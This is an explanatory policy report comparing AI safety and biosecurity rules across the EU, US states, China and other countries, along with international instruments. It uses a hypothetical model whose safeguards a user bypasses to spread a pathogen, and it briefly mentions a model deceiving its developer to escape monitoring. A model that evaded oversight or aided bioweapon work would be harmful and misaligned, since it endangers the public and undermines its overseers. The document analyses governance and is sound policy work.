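# Why there are no global standards for AI safety and biosecurity

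## What a global standard would be, and in what sense it is absent

A global standard is a requirement that is specific enough to check and applies in every country where the activity takes place. It may apply by law or because everyone in the business follows it. AI safety and biosecurity both lack one for their gravest risks. No worldwide rule specifies how developers must test powerful AI models before release or how companies must vet orders for synthetic DNA. The claim that global standards do not exist still needs qualifying, because there are many rules of other kinds. The European Union has a binding regulation on AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a technical standard for DNA producers, governments have issued joint declarations, and nearly every state belongs to a treaty that bans biological weapons.

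### AI safety, biosafety and biosecurity

AI safety here means preventing severe harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Many people use the phrase more widely, to include bias or privacy. The debate centres on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so rules about them need continual revision. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host, 28 countries and the European Union used much the same definition. They also included narrower systems whose harmful capabilities match those of the leading models. This matters for biology, where some of the relevant tools do little except design proteins or genomes.

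Biosafety is protection against accidents with dangerous organisms, such as a technician pricking a finger on a contaminated needle. Biosecurity is protection against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of organisms, materials and knowledge. The same locks, inventories and training help with both, and *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), the World Health Organization's (WHO) advice to laboratories and their regulators, treats the two as inseparable. It also cautions that "biosecurity" has a different meaning in farming and conservation, where it refers to invasive species and the release of modified organisms.

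Dual-use research and technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily might help vaccine designers prepare for a natural mutation, but it might also show an attacker what to build. WHO prefers the term "high-consequence research" for the most serious dual-use work, and its warning signs include greater transmissibility, resistance to vaccines or treatment, and the ability to evade diagnostic tests.

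AI and biology now come up in the same meetings because AI can help with the intellectual part of biological work, including explaining methods, planning experiments and proposing new genetic sequences. The governments at Bletchley named biotechnology, along with cybersecurity, as an area of particular concern. In August 2026 the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who chairs talks on strengthening the biological weapons treaty, opened a session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to independent observer Richard Guthrie's daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

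Turning a design into an organism still takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a weapon generally needs a means of delivery too. Ordering DNA is one of the steps where a design often passes through another company, so it is a natural place for a check. Synthesis screening means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before filling the order. The screener looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

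Screening also illustrates the weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. If nine suppliers refuse a suspicious order and the tenth fills it, the customer still gets the DNA. AI models raise a similar worry, since people can use a model far from the country where its developer trained it. This is the main reason for wanting a *global* standard in these two fields, when separate national rules would be enough in many others.

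### Norms, laws, treaties, frameworks and standards

People who call for global standards often mean different things. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, with or without legal force. A law is a rule that a state can enforce against people and firms under its authority. A treaty is an agreement by which states bind themselves under international law, and it may have no effect on a laboratory or company until a government passes a law to carry it out. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, works this way. Every member must adopt its own implementing measures but can decide the details, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs for countries still outside the treaty.

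A framework is an agreement that sets aims, establishes bodies and procedures, and leaves specific requirements to later texts. The ozone agreements are the usual example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states accepted binding but mostly general commitments to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules two years later.

An engineering standard has that kind of detail from the start. Lawyers sometimes use the word in the opposite sense. They call "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" a rule and "do not drive recklessly" a standard, because a court has to decide afterwards what counted as reckless. Much of the confusion about "AI standards" probably comes from this difference in usage.

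Countries can reconcile their requirements in two ways. Harmonisation means making the rules of several countries the same, as the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does for its member states. Mutual recognition leaves the rules different, but each country accepts compliance with the other's rules as sufficient. If Japan and Canada had different procedures for testing a frontier model, for instance, each could accept a test that a developer had passed under the other's procedure. Mutual recognition requires less legislation than harmonisation but more trust, since each government has to believe that the other enforces its rules.

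A national rule can also affect companies abroad without any international agreement. A market-access rule is a national rule that foreign firms must meet to sell to that country's buyers. If the market is large enough, the rule can change how companies that want to sell there operate well beyond the country's borders.

### Four scales for comparing agreements

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales for the "legalization" of international arrangements: obligation, precision and delegation. An arrangement can score high on one and low on another. These scales help compare instruments as different as a treaty and a technical manual.

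Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who have accepted it. Unconditional duties are the strongest form. Duties with escape clauses are weaker; the standard arms-control provision, for example, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Promises to "endeavour" to do something rank lower still, followed by recommendations and then by texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to create legal duties.

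Precision is the degree to which a rule spells out what someone must do in a given situation. If a rule is too vague, nobody can tell whether conduct complies with it. Abbott and colleagues point out that vagueness matters more between states than within them. A national court can give a vague law a definite meaning, case by case, but few international bodies have that power, so states usually interpret the vague norms that govern them for themselves. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. A driver who normally does 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for one that sets a limit of 55.

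Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It partly overlaps with verification, the means by which parties find out whether the others are keeping the agreement, because an international inspectorate is one form of delegation. Verification still has to be assessed separately, because parties can check on each other with little delegation. Abbott and colleagues rate the US–Soviet arms control treaties low on delegation, yet each side watched the other's missiles with its own satellites.

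All three scales describe a rule only as it applies to those who have accepted it, so a pact between two small countries could score highest on each without affecting the rest of the world. A claim about *global* standards needs a fourth scale, coverage, which is how much of the relevant activity the rule reaches. The number of signatories is at best a rough guide to coverage. For frontier models, the countries that matter most are the few where companies train them, while for synthetic DNA, any country with a supplier matters.

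| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | High | Low: the ban depends on purpose | Low: no formal verification | Near-universal |
| ISO 20688-2 on synthetic DNA (2024) | Low: voluntary | High | Low | Producers anywhere that choose to adopt it |
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for the most capable models | High | Medium to high | High: European Commission | The EU market |
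| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low | Low | Low | 29 countries and the EU, including the US and China |

Abbott and colleagues themselves rate technical standards low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. The other ratings come from applying their indicators to the four texts, and some are open to dispute.

The BWC is the hardest to rate on precision. Its members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The undertaking does not list forbidden organisms or set numerical limits on quantity. It therefore covers whatever biologists may later invent, but an outsider who finds a freezer full of a dangerous bacterium cannot tell from the freezer alone whether its owner has broken the treaty. Since 1986 the members have agreed to submit annual reports on matters such as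 high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, but each government writes its own. The treaty does best on coverage. UNODA counts 189 parties, and *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

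The technical standard is nearly the opposite, in that it is specific but voluntary. ISO (2024) defines a sequence of concern by a minimum length of 50 base pairs (the paired units that make up double-stranded DNA) and lists the customer and order records that a producer should control. Even its requirements, which ISO marks with "shall", apply only to producers that choose to follow the standard. Some of the provisions most relevant to biosecurity are only recommendations, which ISO marks with "should". In the clause on managing biological risk, these include screening sequences against a list of pathogens and toxins and having a procedure to establish that customers are legitimate.

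The EU AI Act is the clear exception among AI rules because it is binding. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* observes that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act sets a precise threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the duties it places on developers whose models cross that threshold are broader. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). According to the compliance guide *GPAI models*, developers must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious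 incidents.

What counts as enough testing or mitigation depends on further texts and on the Commission, which can also amend the threshold and designate models below it. *The Concept of International Delegation* cautions that high precision can go with low delegation, since detailed instructions leave an agency less to decide. The scores in a row therefore should not be added up.

The Bletchley Declaration scores low on three scales. The governments that agreed to it resolved to build risk-based policies, while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They set no test or threshold and assigned no one to check compliance. In exchange, they got China and the United States to agree to the same text, which New Zealand joined a year later.

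Neither AI safety nor biosecurity has a single instrument that is binding, precise, verified and worldwide. Detailed binding rules are regional, and precise international standards are voluntary. The ban on biological weapons binds almost every state, but it lacks detail and a way to check compliance. Biosecurity is still closer to a global standard, because nearly all governments have accepted a legal duty on biological weapons. On frontier AI models, the major powers have agreed that there is a problem but have accepted no common duty.

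This bar is arguably too high, since many useful agreements fall short of it. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more legalization is better, and weaker forms may suit states whose interests diverge. Even the Montreal Protocol began with little delegated authority. In reports for CBW Events, Guthrie credits the BWC, despite its missing institutions, with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This is an experienced observer's judgement that cannot be tested, but it is a good reason not to treat an unverified ban as worthless. The four-part test identifies what is absent, but it does not show whether the absence matters or whether something short of a universal instrument could make up for it.

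### Four explanations

A common explanation for the lack of global standards is that national priorities differ. Governments rank risks differently, and a country without a frontier AI company or a large biotechnology industry may care more about access to the technology than about limits on it. The "national circumstances" wording at Bletchley fits this explanation. If differing priorities were the main obstacle, countries with similar priorities should be able to agree on precise common rules, and many of the others should join them if offered money or technical help.

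Two governments may fear the same catastrophe and still refuse a limit because each expects the other to take advantage of its restraint. If such rivalry were the reason there is no global standard, allies would agree with one another, and rivals would agree mainly on matters of little military or commercial value.

Another possible explanation is that states would accept limits if they could tell who was cheating. A small laboratory is easy to hide, a training run may be hard to measure from outside, and an inspection thorough enough to establish compliance might expose trade or military secrets. If the difficulty of verification prevents agreement, binding rules should exist where compliance is easy to observe and be missing where it is not, even between states on good terms.

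The last explanation is vetoes. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can stop a decision, and at home a new government can abandon what the last one negotiated. If vetoes are the obstacle, texts should fail despite wide support. The BWC talks of August 2026 partly fit this pattern. According to CBW Events, the vast majority of delegations had signalled broad support for the direction of the draft report, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions; that week the United States also stood alone against a compromise on how to select scientific experts. But a veto explains only how an objection prevails, not why a delegation objects, which may be because of rivalry, fear of inspection or different priorities. The most informative cases are therefore those in which one of these obstacles is absent, such as when allies share a priority but still write different rules,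 or when no single state can block a forum's decision but its members still fail to reach one.

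## AI safety rules in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere

The European Union, China, South Korea and several American states have binding rules that cover the most capable AI models. The US federal government, the United Kingdom and Japan rely on voluntary arrangements.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Before release, its testers find that the model can guide someone without laboratory training through growing and spreading a dangerous virus. The company adds safeguards and releases the model to the public. Months later, a user bypasses the safeguards and spreads a pathogen. Sixty people fall seriously ill, and two of them die. The company's legal obligations, and to whom it owes them, depend on where it operates.

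### The European Union

The company's European duties begin before release. Its model is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, including protecting the model against theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail on testing. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that level, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They explain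 that judgement in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code does not set a threshold for acceptable biological assistance, so the company in the example would set its own and justify it to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

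After the attack, the Act would require the company to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for even a single death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. The company would therefore have ten days from learning that its model was involved.

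Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this company could face about $300 million. The EU does not require a licence, so the company can release the model without waiting for an answer from the AI Office, but it risks the Commission later ordering the model off the market.

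The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

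### The United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the government would handle frontier models. It then kept the resulting framework private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government tests for, and a foreign regulator could hardly accept the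 results.

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is public but only a page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls must cover biosecurity, among other areas. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns.

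The accord has no force of law and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), goes no further on legislation than "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the company in the example had signed, it would have promised to monitor the model for biological risk and to bring in an outside evaluator. It would not have to publish the finding, tell any official about the attack or pay a fine for breaking these promises.

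#### California

The states have gone further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a capability is dangerous, what they do about it, and how they use those assessments in deciding whether to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

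SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, which the company's testers found its model does. The law exempts information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere. The company might argue that its model only repeats what a determined reader could find in journals, although a model that coaches a novice step by step arguably does more than that. The company may also redact its published summary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and these grounds would probably cover the details of a biological finding.

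The state may learn of the problem privately before the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model. But SB 53 does not require an official to approve a release, and it sets no test that a model must pass. If the company's framework commits it to hold back a model with this biological capability, releasing the model anyway is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

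After the attack, the company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Sixty serious illnesses from a model-assisted pathogen would almost certainly qualify as a critical safety incident. Five would be less clear, because the relevant category is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the definition of that risk starts at more than 50 people. A model that broke into another firm's computers and injured nobody would usually not qualify, unless it caused very large damage or deceived its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

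All developers of models above the compute threshold, including smaller firms, must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment that gave the law its final form, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, and copies its requirements for a framework and published summaries. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the company must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Wiley Rein's *New York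 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the result "another unique state standard", despite the shared language.

Fines in New York rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts and does not address whether the model is safe.

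New York came close to a stronger rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that bill, the company's biological finding could have made the release itself unlawful. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that repealed the article containing the ban and replaced it with rules modelled on California's.

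Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) describe as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York. The audit checks compliance with the law, and developers will have to publish the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor can find that a company ignored its own framework but cannot veto a release. Most of the law applies from January 2027 and the audit requirement from January 2028,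 with the same penalties as in New York.

California's new laws of autumn 2026, including SB 813, are part of an effort to set up a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring compare this process with the outside auditor in the White House accord.

#### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could replace the state rules with one statute. It has not done so, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The administration then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal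 Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws are already void where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Pressure may still weaken state laws without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

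The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

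The argument over the bill is a domestic version of the one over global standards. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national rulebook and says that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, responds that states can try different approaches and Congress can learn from them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both positions. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and the National Governors Association took a similar view of national and international risks in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. There is more agreement about who should handle the gravest risks than the lawsuits suggest. The dispute is mostly about what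 happens if Congress overrides state AI laws and then does little to regulate AI itself.

### China

China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. The leading American chatbots do not officially operate in mainland China, so the example here is a Chinese company with the same model. Its main duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any large public chatbot.

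The Measures give little detail on how to do the assessment. The detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose 2024 document on the basic security of generative AI services became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. These figures are more exact than anything in the European or American rules. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but it works much like law because providers use it to prepare their filings and regulators use it to judge them. A rating of the standard by itself would not capture this effect.

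The tests mostly concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) covers biological weapons more clearly, addressing the misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge as well as loss of control, but it is guidance. A Chinese developer could therefore pass the standard filing test without running the kind of biological evaluation that the European Code requires. Regulators could still object to the company's finding if they knew of it. The Measures also exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so, unlike SB 53, they would not cover a dangerous model that the company used only internally.

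The attack might trigger two reporting duties. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities, but this duty has no deadline in hours. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office. It is doubtful that these rules cover a disease outbreak that a chatbot helped cause, since they deal with damage to networks, systems and data.

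Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. They also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Control over access is a stronger sanction than fines, because in practice a public chatbot can launch only after the regulator has accepted its filing, and authorities can order a service to suspend.

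### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them, often before release, by agreement with the developers. The institute might well have found the biological capability itself, but it could not have compelled the company to hand over the model or delay its release.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any.

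Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no penalties. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice.

### One model and one incident compared

The table applies these rules to the example. The rows for New York and Illinois describe duties that begin in 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Testing before release | Publication | Report of the attack | Largest fine | Power to stop the release |
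|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic risks, including biological weapons under the Code | Summaries where they help manage the risk | AI Office, within 10 days of learning of the model's role in a death (Code) | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall, but no prior approval |
| US federal government | Voluntary | None required | None required | None | No AI safety statute gives one |
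| California | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own method | Framework and summaries of results | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York | As in California | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Not on safety grounds |
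| Illinois | Similar, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Similar, with audit results | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China | Mainly content, by a national standard | Model name and filing number | Authorities, no fixed time; provincial cyberspace office in 4 hours if a serious cybersecurity incident | 10 million yuan | Yes, in practice before launch |
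| United Kingdom | Voluntary | None required | None required | None | No |
| South Korea | Risks over the model's life | That the service uses AI | Ministry receives results of risk management; no fixed deadline for an incident | 30 million won | Can order a violation to stop |
| Japan | Voluntary | None required | None required | None | No |

Governments could reconcile the deadlines without giving up much. A company that files within 72 hours meets the limits in New York, Illinois and California, and the Code's ten-day limit for a death. To meet China's four-hour limit, a company would probably need to file a short first notice and send the details later. The forms differ even less than the deadlines. California and New York require the same four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model.

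Both states' laws include a limited form of mutual recognition. Each lets its agency accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, although New York still requires a copy of the report. Neither law extends this to foreign rules. A legislature could add European reports with a short amendment if it trusted the AI Office to pass on what it learned.

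Thresholds could converge as well. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations currently brings systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53. The Commission can amend its threshold, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, taking account of thresholds in international standards. Fines would be harder to align. The example company's maximum fine in Europe is about 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. But companies can manage with unequal fines, because a company that obeys the stricter rule also satisfies the weaker one.

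A shared form or deadline does not settle who decides on a release when the company considers its new safeguards adequate and the regulator does not. In that case, the Commission can take the model off the European market, and Chinese authorities can refuse to let the service open. In California the release remains lawful as long as the company has followed its own framework and told the truth about it. If the Commission accepted a Californian filing as sufficient, it would lose its power to refuse. To match Europe, California would have to let officials overrule a company's judgement of its own model, and when New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, the ban was later removed in negotiations.

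This gap between Europe and the United States comes from a disagreement over whether a government or a company should make the final decision, not from different fears. The European Code, the three state laws and the White House accord all cover biological threats, and California and New York define the danger in nearly identical terms. China is closer than the United States to Europe's position on who decides, but further from it on what to test, so European regulators would learn little from a Chinese licence about whether the model could help someone spread a virus.

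## International bodies and declarations on AI

No international body can order a company to test an AI model or take one off the market. Since 2023 governments have set up a series of summits, a code of conduct with a reporting scheme, a human rights treaty, a network of testing institutes, two United Nations bodies and an organisation in Shanghai. These can publish, advise and bring people together, but national governments and companies still make the decisions about any particular model.

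### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss severe risks from frontier models. The governments there issued a declaration and commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions of the report came out in January 2025 and February 2026, by which time the summits were largely about other subjects.

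The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a common standard. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Separately, 27 governments and the European Union, but not China, signed a statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to bring proposals to the next summit.

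The next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France, the host, gave much of the programme to investment, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while the British government complained that the statement did too little to address global governance and national security.

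India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed its declaration, but everything in it is voluntary. Companies at Seoul had promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. In New Delhi they promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said during the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

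The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the promises became weaker. Wider participation explains some of the weakening, since a government without a frontier developer gains little from a threshold that no company on its territory will reach. But work on the Seoul thresholds stalled even among governments that had already agreed to it. The change of US administration three weeks before the Paris summit probably mattered more than the wider participation.

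### The G7 code and the OECD reporting scheme

The G7 is a group of seven large, wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2023 its members agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, named after the Japanese city that hosted the G7 that year. It lists 11 actions, including testing for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting models against theft and sharing information about incidents.

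The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first answers, published two months later, came from about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the companies answer the same questions, readers can compare them, which no summit declaration allows.

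The company in the earlier example could file a report that describes its biological testing in general terms and omits the results. The OECD would not send anyone to check, and the company could stop reporting the following year without penalty.

The G7 countries are nearly all military allies, and they agreed on what developers should do but still left it voluntary, so rivalry between the members is a poor explanation for this weakness. Each may have feared binding its own companies while Chinese ones remained free. But the EU bound its companies a few months later and the United States did not, so the disagreement over who should make the final decision also exists within the G7.

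### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025, but China has not signed.

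A state that signs the convention does not have to carry it out unless it also ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. None of the signatories ratified it in the first year.

Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, act on them, and give people a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention leaves the method to each party, and it has three large exemptions:

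- National defence is outside the convention altogether, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Parties must cover public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies they may choose "other appropriate measures" in place of the convention's own obligations.

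The last exemption matters most for frontier models, because private companies develop them. A government could ratify the convention and meet its obligations regarding those companies with measures it designs itself. The exemption for research would also cover much of the period before release, when a developer first discovers what a model can do. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss issues and make recommendations but cannot overrule a government.

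### The network of national institutes

National AI safety institutes do the technical work that declarations leave out. Ten members formed a network after the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same model, first in different languages and later on tasks where the model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on its own.

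Small differences in method could change the results of these exercises, which is a practical obstacle to mutual recognition of test results. If the institutes settled on one method, it could become the precise part of a future standard, but the network cannot require a member to use it or a company to submit a model.

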